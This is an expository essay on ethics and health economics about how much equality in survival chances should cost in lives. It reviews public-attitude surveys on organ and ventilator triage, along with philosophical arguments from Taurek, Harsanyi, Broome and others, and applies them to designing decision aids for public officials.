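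### Livers and ventilators

In studies of organ allocation, equality can mean losing far more than 100 lives in 1,100. *Public perceptions of the importance of prognosis in allocating transplantable livers* asked prospective jurors to distribute livers among groups of children with different prognoses. The wider the gap in prognosis, the less often people divided the livers equally. But even when the prognoses differed by 60%, fewer than a quarter of respondents gave every liver to the group with the better outlook. With 100 livers and survival chances of, say, 80% and 20%, an equal division would save 50 children on average, while giving all the livers to the first group would save 80. *Distributing scarce livers* (Ubel and Loewenstein, 1996) also found that the public put a very high value on giving everyone a chance at an organ, even if that meant saving significantly fewer lives.

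Part of this is probably error. In the study of children's livers, people's willingness to use prognosis depended partly on whether they understood how to use it, and also on how they felt about applying prognostic figures to individuals rather than groups. The second factor is closer to a moral view.

Recent triage experiments seem to point the other way. Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, asked 1,998 people in Europe and North America to imagine sitting on an ethics committee with one ventilator and two patients, both of whom had almost no chance of surviving without it. They used a conjoint experiment, which means they randomly varied eight attributes of the patients, including age, chance of survival, disability and whether they had children, so that they could estimate the effect of each one separately. Each participant judged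 ten pairs, and in the last five they could also choose a lottery that gave both patients an equal chance of getting the ventilator.

Chance of survival had the largest effect on who got the ventilator. A patient with an 80% chance was 29.9 percentage points more likely to get it than one with a 20% chance. Being 75 instead of 25 lowered the probability by 28.3 points. Having children raised it by 9.4 points and being vaccinated by 7.7, while disability made no significant difference. Participants chose the lottery in 20.3% of the pairs that offered it, and 61.6% of participants chose it at least once. They also rated the fairness of eight procedures from 1 to 6. Giving priority to the best prognosis had the highest average rating, 5.0, and random selection had the lowest, 2.4.

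The overall figure of 20.3% doesn't show how many people would have used the lottery when doing so lowered the expected number of survivors. The software drew survival chances at random from three levels, so both patients had the same chance in about a third of the pairs, and some people may have used the lottery mainly to break these ties.

Other surveys also find little enthusiasm for lotteries. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of attitudes to rationing in neonatal intensive care, most respondents sent a lifeboat to save five people instead of one, though some egalitarian philosophers would toss a coin. People therefore seem to prefer giving every group something to giving every individual an equal chance. Respondents can divide 100 livers between groups, but the only way to share one ventilator equally is a lottery, and most people would rather save the patient more likely to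 live. An aid that turned a preference for an even split into a lottery could satisfy almost nobody.

### How much people would give up for a fair chance

People are more willing to decide by lottery when doing so risks losing a smaller benefit. One experiment in *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* gave 309 people three options: save one endangered person, save another and also spare a third party a lesser harm, or toss a coin to decide which of the two to save. When the lesser harm was a mild headache, 65.4% tossed the coin. When it was more serious, 36.6% tossed the coin and 58.8% chose to save the person whose rescue also spared the third party.

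In a second experiment, 323 people considered a scenario in which an ambulance could reach only one of two drivers, each of whom would otherwise become paraplegic. At one accident, another person also risked either a bruised ankle or the loss of a finger, depending on the version. About half the participants chose to toss a coin when the ankle was at stake, and about a third did when it was the finger. When the driver was the one who would also lose a finger, nearly everyone sent the ambulance to that driver. These answers put a rough upper limit on how much people value equal chances. Many people would give up a trivial benefit to keep the chances equal, but only a minority would let someone lose a finger, which is a far smaller loss than a life.

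The same experiments suggest that people can choose the better outcome without denying anyone's claim. In a case about where to shoot down a drone, five civilians would die whichever building it hit. When one building was a landmark, 18% of participants tossed a coin, compared with 54% when it had a beautiful garden instead. In both versions, more than 91% said that the two groups of civilians had equally strong claims.

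People seem more averse to inequality when the outcomes are differences in quality of life. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, recruited 300 people to match the UK population in age, sex and party support. Acting as policymakers, participants chose between a policy that gave everyone the same quality of life and one that made some people better off and others worse off. They knew that the policy would affect them but not whether they would gain or lose. This is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it.

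The researchers began with a policy that harmed one person in two and lowered the proportion until the participant accepted it. If someone is indifferent when a proportion p of people lose, then

λ = (1 − p) / p

is the number of times more heavily that person weighs the loss than the gain. Leaving out policies that could kill people, the median λ was 4, which corresponds to accepting the unequal policy when one person in five loses. In similar gambles about participants' own medical treatment, the median was 2.2, or roughly one chance in three of the worse result. Overall, 87% were averse to inequality, and 73% were more averse to inequality than to risk in their own lives. Neither attitude depended on political alignment.

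A person who cared only about their own prospects should treat the two kinds of gamble alike, so the extra caution about policies suggests a concern for equality itself, or at least for other people. This evidence is not conclusive, because the personal gambles always came first and were about medicine, while the others were about public policy.

### Lay people, professionals and patients

An official who consults only experts may get an answer that doesn't represent the public. In *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) asked 1,267 people in Switzerland to rate principles for allocating donor organs, hospital beds and joint replacements. For organs, 83.8% of lay people considered it fair to treat the sickest first, and 69.5% approved of a waiting list. General practitioners most often approved of allocating by prognosis (79.7%), though 74.5%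 also accepted treating the sickest first. Both groups thought a lottery very unfair. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes a similar division in Australia, where the public ranked equity highest and transplant professionals ranked utility highest. But it also describes a German interview study in which patients and their representatives favoured people with a longer life expectancy.

Professionals also disagree with each other. Singh, Corlin and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes on Equal Health Care Access versus Efficient Clinical Decisions*, put a version of the screening question to staff at Tufts Medicine, a Massachusetts hospital system. Among the 1,346 who replied, 48% chose equal access. Clinical staff were considerably more likely to choose it than other staff, while administrators leaned towards efficiency. Only about 9% of the staff replied, so the overall percentage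 may not represent the whole staff, but the difference between roles suggests that the administrators who commission a decision aid may care less about equal access than the clinicians who have to use it.

*Benefit in liver transplantation* reports a survey of 502 people in which patients who were waiting for a liver or had received one favoured treating the sickest first, while medical staff, students and other university staff leaned towards treating those who would benefit most. Many of the patients surveyed stood to gain from the sickest-first rule or had already done so, which is a reason to report their answers separately. Their answers should still be included, because they are the people who bear the risk.

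### How the question shapes the answer

Each common method measures something slightly different. A paired choice, such as the screening question, forces people to give something up, but a single answer sets only a limit on how much they value equality. Someone who chooses the cheap test has an equality weight of at least 100 lives for extending the test from half the population to all of it, but the exact weight could be 101 or 900.

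Budget division, as in the liver surveys, lets people express intermediate views. Its weakness is that people also divide the budget equally when they have not understood the figures or want to avoid a hard choice.

Ratings of procedures are easy to collect, but a respondent can approve of rules that conflict. Participants in Keßler and Krumpal's survey gave "sickest first" an average of 4.2 out of 6, not far below the 5.0 for the best prognosis, though the two rules can select opposite patients. The Swiss questions did not say how many fewer people would survive if the sickest came first, so an official can infer little from approval of that rule about how many additional deaths people would accept to follow it.

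The method can change the finding. In Keßler and Krumpal's experiment, it made no difference whether a patient was already on the ventilator. *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Buckwalter and Peterson, 2020) asked US residents to judge whole policies, some of which involved taking equipment from one patient to give to another. These participants agreed with letting the first patient keep it. The results may differ because "already ventilated" is easier to overlook in a list of eight attributes than a policy of taking a ventilator away from somebody.

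Attitudes to disadvantage show a similar contrast. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, a majority of 172 respondents thought disadvantage was irrelevant to who should get a liver. But Buckwalter and Peterson's participants became more willing to give groups equal priority when saving the most lives would have put people of colour at a disadvantage. The samples and questions differed, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a decision aid should describe who loses under each policy before asking users whether that matters.

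#### Asking the same person twice

Surveys for AI systems usually ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 112 people in two studies to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated throughout. On pairs that divided opinion, participants departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time. On uncontroversial pairs in the second study, they did so about 1% of the time. Someone answering at random would do so about 40% of the time.

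In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found a similar range, 6–20%, among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Most of the instability came from the harder pairs, which required more trade-offs. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear pattern. Models trained to predict people's choices also did 5–16% worse for the least stable participants.

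Some of this change is reasonable. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that two interview participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count after the interviewer asked for their reasons. An aid that averaged their earlier and later answers would give the opinion they had abandoned as much weight as their new one.

Unstable answers matter less for group results than for individual ones. Suppose 15% of the people holding each view on the screening question gave the opposite answer by mistake. Such random slips pull percentages towards 50%, so the public's settled support would be about 59% instead of the measured 56% when the cheap test reaches everyone, and 17% instead of 27% when it reaches half. Support would then drop by about 42 points instead of 29. But an aid that learned one resident's values from a single answer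 could easily get them wrong.

#### Hypothetical stakes and self-interest

Nobody in these triage and organ surveys had to live with the result. *One and done?* (Huesch, 2012) describes a survey of Italian medical students about giving a child a repeat transplant. When no one else needed the organ, 76% approved, but only 32% did when ten patients were competing for it. When asked to imagine running the transplant department, 22% said they would change their opinion, and imagining that responsibility is still far from having it. *How Robust Are Value Judgments of Health Inequality Aversion?* (Ali, Tsuchiya and Asaria, 2017) adds that surveys of health inequality have typically used abstract scenarios with unrealistically large reductions in inequality. Someone who would sacrifice a lot to close a huge gap might sacrifice little to narrow an ordinary one.

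Self-interest seems to be a smaller problem, at least in the cases researchers have checked. Physicians, who are unlikely to be on Medicaid, favoured the cheap universal test about as often as the public did. In the coin-toss experiment with the headache, describing the choice in the first person rather than the third made no significant difference.

Designers who still worry about self-interest can ask people to choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which group they will be in. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* recommends this method for choosing principles to govern AI, partly because the public can assess a principle more easily than a dataset of individual choices. But for life-and-death questions, the method can favour one answer. People who think only of their own survival, and don't know whether they will be in the tested half, should choose the better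 test because it gives them a 0.11% chance of rescue instead of 0.10%. Dislike of risk does not change this, since the only outcomes are living and dying. The veil removes people's bias towards their own group, but it can also lead them to consider their own odds instead of fairness.

#### Small probabilities

The tendency to overestimate small probabilities can also imitate a taste for equality. Heidari and colleagues model it by replacing each person's true probability, p, with a felt probability, w(p), and adding these up across the population. One standard curve, which Cooper and colleagues also use, is

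w(p) = 0.77p^0.44 / (0.77p^0.44 + (1 − p)^0.44).

Probability weighting makes a 1% chance feel like about 9%. One life-saving dose allocated by lottery among 100 people then feels like nine doses, while a dose promised to one person feels like one. A lottery that assigns one death among 100 people likewise feels like nine deaths, while a coin toss to decide which of two people dies feels like 0.87 of a death. Heidari and colleagues show that such weighting generally favours spreading benefits widely and concentrating risk on a few people. Their model therefore predicts that people could find the same lottery attractive as a chance of rescue and frightening as a risk of death.

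This objection mostly doesn't apply to the screening result, because the question gave numbers of lives and the proportion tested, with no tiny probabilities to misjudge. It applies more to the findings on life satisfaction, since some of the gambles involved probabilities as low as one in a million. To check, Cooper and colleagues calculated what level of satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution in the UK, where the average is 7.45 out of 10. Their lowest estimate was 5.69, which is 1.76 points below the average. After they corrected for the way people typically weight probabilities, the largest gap was 0.74 points. People were still averse to inequality, but less than half as much on this measure.

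### Measuring a weight that an aid can use

The best-supported finding is that many people will accept somewhat fewer survivors so that nobody goes without treatment. The original studies found this preference among jurors, ethicists and physicians, and it appeared again among hospital staff 25 years later. Neither self-interest nor misjudged probabilities explains it well. It is equally well established that the preference depends on everyone being treated. There is also good evidence that most people reject a lottery when one patient has a much better chance of survival. It is much less certain exactly how much weight anyone gives to equality, or whether people would stand by their answers if real lives depended on them.

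A designer can estimate this value more precisely by varying how many lives the better test would save. Suppose the cheap test would reach everyone and save 1,000 lives, while the better test would reach only half the population. If a resident chooses the cheap test when the better one would save 1,100 lives but switches when it would save 1,300, they value extending testing from half the population to all of it at between 100 and 300 lives. The aid should then repeat the question with the cheap test reaching 90% of people and the better test 40%, phrase it once in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, and ask again a week or two later. If the answer stays within the same range, the aid can use that range. If the resident switches to the better test as soon as the cheap one reaches only 90%, the aid should record a preference for leaving nobody out and should not apply it to budgets that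 cannot reach everyone.

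## Judge whether equal chances can justify fewer survivors

Surveys that estimate how many survivors people would give up for equality can't establish whether people should give up any. Economists and philosophers have argued about that question since the 1950s. Some of their arguments justify equal chances only when equality doesn't reduce the number of survivors, while one implies that an official should toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or fifty.

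### Taurek's coin toss

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines owning the only supply of a life-saving drug. Six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people would save the five. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of them a 50% chance of survival. The argument has four steps:

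1. If the drug belonged to David, he could use it himself without wronging the other five.
2. If David may put his own life first, another owner with no special duties to the five may also put David's life first.
3. An owner therefore has no duty to save the five merely because there are more of them.
4. An owner who cares equally about all six has no reason to favour either side, and giving everyone the same chance best expresses that equal concern.

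Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five, and would do the same with fifty against one. He imagines telling David that five deaths are worse than one, and David replying, "Worse for whom?" None of the five loses more because four others die too. Similarly, many people's mild headaches do not add up to anybody's migraine. Taurek would rescue five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, but thinks the loss of a person matters because of what it means to that person.

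Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions step 2 with a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Perhaps the second stranger may keep the arm rather than save the life. It doesn't seem to follow that a bystander may save the arm and let the first stranger die, since the bystander wouldn't lose an arm. Taurek had considered this case and accepted that the bystander does nothing wrong. He suspected that many who disagree half believe they should give up their own arm to save a stranger, but doubt that they could.

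Few officials could defend that conclusion in public. They also have duties that a private owner lacks. Taurek grants that an army doctor with the last of the army's supply would have to treat five soldiers, even if the doctor preferred to save a friend. So the important part of the argument for a public budget is the claim that separate people's losses do not add up.

Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, denies that we have to choose between counting numbers and giving equal chances. When we can save either one person or five others, one compromise is to give each of the six a ticket in a draw and save all five if any of them wins.

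| Rule | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| One ticket each | 17% | 83% | 4.3 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 3 |

When one person competes with a group of n, the coin toss saves (n − 1)/2 fewer people on average than always saving the group. The ticket draw saves (n − 1)/(n + 1) fewer, which is always less than one. With fifty people in the group, the differences are 24.5 and 0.96. An official can therefore use the ticket draw to give the lone person some chance with little loss in expected survivors, although that chance is small if the group is large.

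### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

The most influential argument for counting survivors is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among risky options follow expected utility theory, which means that the value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The official's preferences follow the same theory.
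- If everyone affected is indifferent between two options, so is the official.

Harsanyi proved that such an official must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Bovens (2014) points out in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects* that the theorem does not guarantee equal weights, so equal weighting is a further premise. If living counts as 1 for each person and dying as 0, the sum with equal weights is the expected number of survivors.

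The hospital with one dose and two patients shows why equality disappears. Let W(p, q) be the value of giving one patient a survival chance of p and the other a chance of q. Under expected utility theory, a coin toss is worth the average of its two results:

W(½, ½) = ½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1).

If it doesn't matter which patient lives, W(1, 0) and W(0, 1) are equal, and W(½, ½) must equal them too, so the official can't rank tossing a coin above simply picking a patient.

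Peter Diamond objected that the coin toss is better, so the official's preferences should not follow expected utility theory even if each patient's do. The official's choice can be unfair to a patient, which need not be a concern when an individual chooses among gambles. If Diamond is right, the toss must also be worth some small risk. It would presumably still be better than picking a patient even if it had a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the dose.

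Harsanyi's defenders have two replies. The simpler one is that the coin toss is no better. Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* attributes this view to several philosophers. The other reply comes from the philosopher John Broome, who would count unfairness as part of the outcome. A patient who dies after the doctor refused to hold a draw has been treated unfairly, unlike one who dies after losing a draw. Once the outcomes include this unfairness, the coin toss leads to better ones, and an official can prefer it without breaking any of Harsanyi's rules.

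Someone could excuse any choice by adding details to its outcomes. To prevent this, Broome distinguishes two outcomes only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Stefánsson prefers to leave fairness out of the description of outcomes, but concedes that neither approach is conclusively supported and treats the choice between them as a modelling decision.

Harsanyi's theorem also depends on agreed probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that it holds under risk, where everyone uses the same probabilities, but not under uncertainty. Under uncertainty, an official can no longer both respect unanimous preferences about risky policies and judge policies by their likely outcomes. If residents seriously dispute the flood estimates, an official can't settle the matter by appealing to the theorem.

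### Fairness and the strength of claims

Broome also has a positive theory of fairness, which Sharadin (2016) defends in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*. In this theory, a claim is a reason, owed to a particular person, for giving that person a good. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When the good can't be divided, a weighted lottery is the next best option because it gives each person a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim.

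Suppose two patients will die without a ventilator, and only one ventilator is available. With it, the first has an 80% chance of survival and the second has a 20% chance. If the strength of a claim depends on the likely benefit, the lottery gives them 80% and 20% chances of getting the ventilator, and the expected number of survivors is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Giving it to the first patient raises that number to 0.80. If the strength depends on need, the claims are equal, and a coin toss gives 0.50. An official must therefore decide what makes a claim strong before applying the theory. Critics have objected that nobody could calculate the right weights, and Sharadin defends Broome against this objection.

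*Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's statement that people with equal claims have received perfect fairness if they all get the same amount of the good, even if they get none. A hospital with one dose and two patients would therefore treat both with perfect fairness if it poured the dose down the sink. Broome answers that fairness is only one consideration. In his view, the good of saving a life outweighs the unfairness of saving only one patient, and a draw for the dose recovers some of the fairness. He would save five people over one rather than toss a coin, as Taurek proposed, but his theory does not specify how many survivors an official should give up for fairness.

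### Priority for the person with the lower chance

Stefánsson defends a narrower principle. Ahmed has a 50% chance of surviving the next year and Bogart a 66.7% chance, and they are alike in every other morally relevant way. A planner can raise either man's chance by 10 percentage points. The expected number of survivors is the same whoever gets the help, but Stefánsson would help Ahmed. The planner can tell Bogart that his claim is weaker because he was already more likely to live, but could not give Ahmed a similar reason for helping Bogart instead.

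This is a version of the Pigou–Dalton principle, that an improvement of a fixed size does more good if it goes to the worse-off person. Economists usually apply the principle to well-being, but Stefánsson argues that the usual reason for it, that worse-off people have stronger claims, applies equally well to chances of survival. The principle also explains why many people would rescue a trapped miner. Suppose a rescue would raise one miner's chance of survival from zero to 98%, while spending the same money on safety would raise 100 other miners' chances from 98% to 98.98%. Both options add 0.98 expected survivors. Stefánsson favours the rescue, using an extra assumption that lets a planner divide the large benefit into parts and compare each part with one of the small benefits.

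The main objection comes from a rule called State Dominance. If one option's outcome is at least as good as another's however events turn out, that option is at least as good overall. One patient lives whether the doctor tosses a coin or picks whom to save, so by this rule picking is at least as good as tossing.

Stefánsson replies with an example in which following the rule means ignoring what everybody wants. Ann likes risk and Bell dislikes it. Under one policy, a coin toss decides whether Ann's lifetime well-being is 30 or 70, and Bell gets 50 for certain. Under the other, Bell faces the gamble and Ann gets 50. Both women prefer the first policy. But whichever way the coin lands, the two policies produce the same two levels of well-being, with Ann's and Bell's swapped, so an impartial planner who accepts State Dominance must be indifferent between them. Stefánsson concludes that planners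 should reject the rule.

The reply is less convincing for survival budgets. Ann and Bell disagree about how much risk to accept, which can't happen when the only outcomes are living and dying. Stefánsson thinks that once planners allow one exception to State Dominance, it is hard to see why they shouldn't allow another for unequal chances. That makes the second exception possible, but it gives someone who doubts that equal chances matter no new reason to accept it.

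The principle also does not justify accepting fewer survivors. It compares improvements of the same size, and the improvements in real budgets usually differ. In the flood town and the fire town, moving from spending everything on the fire to an even split raises each flood resident's chance of survival by 2 percentage points and lowers each fire resident's by 14. Supporting the even split requires giving much stronger priority to people with low chances.

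Bovens measures how strongly an official cares about the worse off with a number, α, which runs from 0, where only the average chance counts, towards 1, where only the lowest chance counts. The official's α determines what equal chance for both towns the official would consider just as good as the unequal chances. To calculate it, one raises each town's chance to the power (1 − 2α)/(1 − α), averages the results, and raises that average to the reciprocal power.

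| Strength of concern, α | All on fire (60% and 98%) is as good as | Even split (62% and 84%) is as good as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.0% each | 73.0% each |
| 1/3 | 77.8% each | 72.6% each |
| 2/3 | 74.4% each | 71.3% each |

The even split ranks higher only when α exceeds about 0.83. Someone can coherently prefer equal chances that strongly, but a mild preference is not enough to justify the even split.

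### Choosing before anyone knows their place

Suppose the residents had to choose a policy before they knew which town they would live in. Spending everything on the fire would give each of them a 79% chance of survival, and the even split would give 73%. Taurek's six could likewise agree on a policy before anyone knew who would need the whole supply. Saving the five would then give each of the six an 83% chance, compared with 50% from the coin toss. On this argument, a policy that everybody would have chosen for their own sake is fair even to the people who later lose by it.

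The flood resident can reply that they never had a 79% chance. They would have chosen the policy if they hadn't known where they lived, but they never actually made that choice. Someone who has always lived beside the river has a 60% chance under that policy and would be bearing a risk for other people's benefit. This is Albert's complaint in Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's example, where a stranger lets him lose some of his sight so that Bob can gain.

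Sometimes, though, people really don't know how a policy will affect them. A hospital can adopt a rule for allocating organs before most of the people it will affect fall ill. The argument is then much stronger, because people who don't yet know who will need an organ really do gain from the rule. It weakens as people learn more about their own prospects, for example from a family history of liver disease. An aid can help by recording what the people affected knew about their own risks when officials adopted the policy.

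Bovens also questions whether officials must follow the choices people would make for themselves. People who gamble and lose can accept responsibility for it, but good people find it harder to live with having gambled and lost on someone else's behalf. Bovens therefore thinks a planner may reasonably be more cautious than the people affected would be. This could matter when a treatment offers a gamble between good and poor health, but this argument gives no reason to choose a lower chance of survival, because that is the less cautious choice.

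### Are equity judgments misused rules of thumb?

The psychologist Jonathan Baron instead questions where the preference comes from. In *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments* (1993), he treats many judgments about equity as rules of thumb that can lead people away from the choice that does the most good. In *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (1994), he suggests that this happens because people learn a rule in cases where it has good results, then follow it in cases where its original purpose no longer applies.

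Equal division fits this account well. Sharing food or money equally often does the most good, because an extra meal is worth more to a hungry person than to someone who has eaten. Chances of survival work differently, because raising ten people's chances by ten percentage points each saves one life on average, whether they started at 20% or at 80%. If people prefer to spread chances evenly only because they are used to sharing food and money, an official has little reason to accept more deaths to satisfy that preference.

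Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, tested for a mistake of this kind. People rated how good various amounts of money or years of life would be for an individual. These ratings already reflected that each extra dollar or year adds less benefit than the one before. When the researchers then described distributions using the ratings instead of dollars or years, people made the same allowance again, as if an extra unit of benefit were worth less to someone who already had a lot of benefit.

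Baron's critics can reply that this is not a mistake, because someone who believes that worse-off people deserve priority would deliberately give the same answers. They can also say that calling those answers biased assumes that utilitarianism is correct. Greene and Baron have some evidence against this defence. They found a similar pattern in one experiment with gambles, and priority for worse-off people does not explain why somebody would be too cautious about a gamble that affects only one person.

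The evidence probably supports a mixed conclusion. *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* considers more than a dozen apparent contradictions in moral reasoning and concludes that many departures from utilitarian judgment reflect biases familiar from other kinds of decision, but that some come from strong moral rules. An official therefore has good reason to discount a preference that changes with the wording, as the preference for screening everyone partly did. But Taurek and Broome give reasons for equal chances that don't depend on how many people find the idea attractive, so Baron's account of where such preferences come from does not refute those reasons.

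### Which benefits can outweigh a fair chance

A view between Taurek's and Harsanyi's is that small benefits should be ignored when a fair chance of living is at stake. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines a choice between saving one person, and saving another person while also curing a third person's sore throat. Many people would still toss a coin, because the sore throat seems too trivial to justify denying the first person a 50% chance of survival.

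In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) proposes a principle for such cases, Aggregate Relevant Claims. Officials may add up different people's claims, but only those that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. So saving a large number of people from being permanently bedridden can outweigh saving one person from death, but curing very minor harms cannot, however many people suffer them. This view fits the surveys in which most people tossed a coin when a headache was at stake but far fewer did when someone could lose a finger.

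This principle offers less help to someone who would accept fewer survivors to give people equal chances. A second life has as strong a claim as the first, so five lives outweigh one. To justify tossing a coin between groups of different sizes, an official needs a different view, that a small difference in numbers doesn't cancel the claim to a fair chance. Suppose the choice is between saving 100 people and saving 101 others. Tossing a coin instead of saving the larger group lowers the expected number of survivors by half a person, compared with two people when the choice is between one person and five. An official who weighs fairness against lives, as Broome does, could toss the coin in the first case and save the five in the second.

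The standard objection to Voorhoeve's principle is that it can produce a circular ranking. Enough cases of paralysis outweigh one death, and enough lost fingers outweigh those cases of paralysis, but one death outweighs any number of lost fingers. Defenders can reply that the right choice depends on which options are available. On this view, if the official can prevent only one of the three harms, the lost fingers don't count because they are too minor compared with a death, and the official should prevent the paralysis. The drawback of this reply is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. An aid that follows the principle should therefore compare all the options together, because comparing them in pairs might not identify a best one.

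The principle is harder to apply to risk. Suppose the safety money would protect 10,000 miners instead of 100, and would again raise each one's chance of survival by 0.98 percentage points. It would then save 98 lives on average, while the rescue would still save only 0.98. If each miner's claim is to a tiny improvement in their chances, those claims may be too weak to count, in which case the official should rescue the trapped miner. If claims depend instead on the deaths the money would actually prevent, about 98 people have claims as strong as the trapped miner's. An official has to decide between these views before using the principle for public health, where most programmes reduce small risks for many people.

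### Equal risks can make mass deaths more likely

Sharing risk equally can change the chance that many people die together, even when the expected number of deaths stays the same. Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that risk equity conflicts with catastrophe aversion, the preference for avoiding such large losses of life. The proof assumes that one person's death does not make another's more or less likely.

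Suppose one person has a 1/2 risk of death and another has an independent 1/4 risk. Making the risks equal, at 3/8 each, leaves the expected number of deaths at 0.75 but makes both the best and worst results more likely. The chance that neither dies rises from 24/64 to 25/64, and the chance that both die rises from 8/64 to 9/64.

This always happens with independent risks. If an official moves an amount of risk δ from a person with risk p to a person with a lower risk q, the chance that both die becomes

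(p − δ)(q + δ) = pq + δ(p − q − δ).

The last term is positive as long as the gap between the two risks is larger than δ, and the gap has to be that large for the first person's risk to stay at or above the second's. Someone who values equal risks for their own sake therefore has to choose a less predictable number of deaths over a more predictable one with the same average.

*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows that the conflict can disappear when deaths are not independent. The expected number of deaths is 0.75 in every row of this table.

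| Individual risks | How the deaths are related | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/4 | Independent | 24/64 | 32/64 | 8/64 |
| 3/8 each | Independent | 25/64 | 30/64 | 9/64 |
| 3/8 each | Slightly less likely to die together | 24/64 | 32/64 | 8/64 |
| 3/8 each | Never die together | 16/64 | 48/64 | 0 |
| 3/8 each | Always die together | 40/64 | 0 | 24/64 |

Starting from the first row, equalising the risks makes deaths more concentrated if the new correlation is above −1/15 and less concentrated if it is below. For two people, Bernard and colleagues prove that making risks more equal always makes deaths more concentrated if the correlation stays the same or rises. They give the example of a better navigation system for cars. It could reduce the differences between good and bad drivers, but a software bug in it could also make every car crash on the same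 day.

With three or more people, an aid can't calculate how equalizing risks changes the chance that everyone dies from the correlations between pairs alone. Bernard and colleagues construct a case in which two of three people's risks become more equal, and no pair of risks is correlated before or after the change. The number of deaths becomes more variable, yet the chance that all three die falls from 2/16 to zero. A designer therefore needs a model of which people would die together, such as everyone downstream of the same dam.

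That model will sometimes favour an even split. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, describe two cities of 50 people and a hurricane that might destroy either one, but not both. An official can remove all the risk from one city or halve the risk in each. Both options leave the same chance that 50 people die, and so the same expected deaths, but the even split gives everyone the same risk. An official who cares only about survivors therefore has no reason to object to it.

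Gajdos and colleagues think that people also care about whom they would die with. They describe two ways of using a lifeboat that give each passenger the same risk of death and produce the same probabilities for the number of deaths. The heaviest passenger risks dying alone in only one of them. They argue that a society may reasonably prefer the other, but an aid that records only individual risks and numbers of deaths could not distinguish between the two.

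Early evidence suggests that most people want to avoid several deaths at once, but it doesn't show that they would accept unequal risks to do so. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, from 1982, describes a choice between the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population of N people and independent risks of 1/N for everyone. The results suggest that a majority leaned towards the certain loss. With 100 people, the independent risks give about a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more do. But if the unidentified victim is equally likely to be anyone, each person's risk is 1/N under both options, so people who chose the certain loss may not have been giving up any equality.

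### What an adviser can support

Bovens compares four ways of sharing benefits between two people, three of which are possible when the benefit is survival. An official can pick who survives, a coin toss can decide which person survives, or a coin toss can decide whether both live or both die. On average, one person survives under each of the three.

| | Equal chances | Equal results | No risk that both die | Nobody's life depends on luck |
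|---|---|---|---|---|
| A toss decides who lives | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A toss decides whether both live | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An official picks who lives | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of these four aims is coherent, but no option achieves them all. Two people who call themselves egalitarians can therefore disagree about the two coin tosses if one cares more about people sharing the same fate and the other cares more about avoiding a catastrophe. An aid should include a separate question about each aim, because a single "fairness" score would hide this disagreement.

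Bovens and Fleurbaey find in *Evaluating life or death prospects* (2012) that officials can more often respect both aims about people's chances and aims about final results when the only outcomes are life and death. One reason is that, if the risks are independent, people's individual chances determine the probability of every possible result. An aid can then calculate from those chances alone whether dividing the risk more equally would also make several deaths at once more likely.

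The safest egalitarian preference to act on is one that does not reduce the number of survivors or make a catastrophe more likely. One example is the preference for drawing lots between two patients with the same prognosis. Diamond, Broome and Stefánsson all favour the draw, and someone who counts only survivors is indifferent to it, so the official can hold it without going against any of these views.

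Giving up survivors to equalize chances is harder to defend, but not incoherent. The case is strongest when someone would otherwise have no chance and a lottery would sacrifice few survivors, as in the ticket draw for David. It is much weaker for the flood town, whose residents already have a 60% chance. Taurek's way of comparing losses one person at a time gives it little support there, since no flood resident gains as much as any fire resident loses.

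These arguments all concern people's chances, claims or final results, so none of them supports equal spending for its own sake or an even split among hazards that every resident shares. None of these philosophers recommends letting both patients die so that neither is favoured.

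## Set the weight of equality when its moral value is uncertain

An official who is willing to accept fewer survivors for more equality has to tell a decision aid how to make that trade. The rule matters as well as the weight given to equality, because some rules lead to far more deaths than others for the same gain in equality.

### Four ways to write fairness into the calculation

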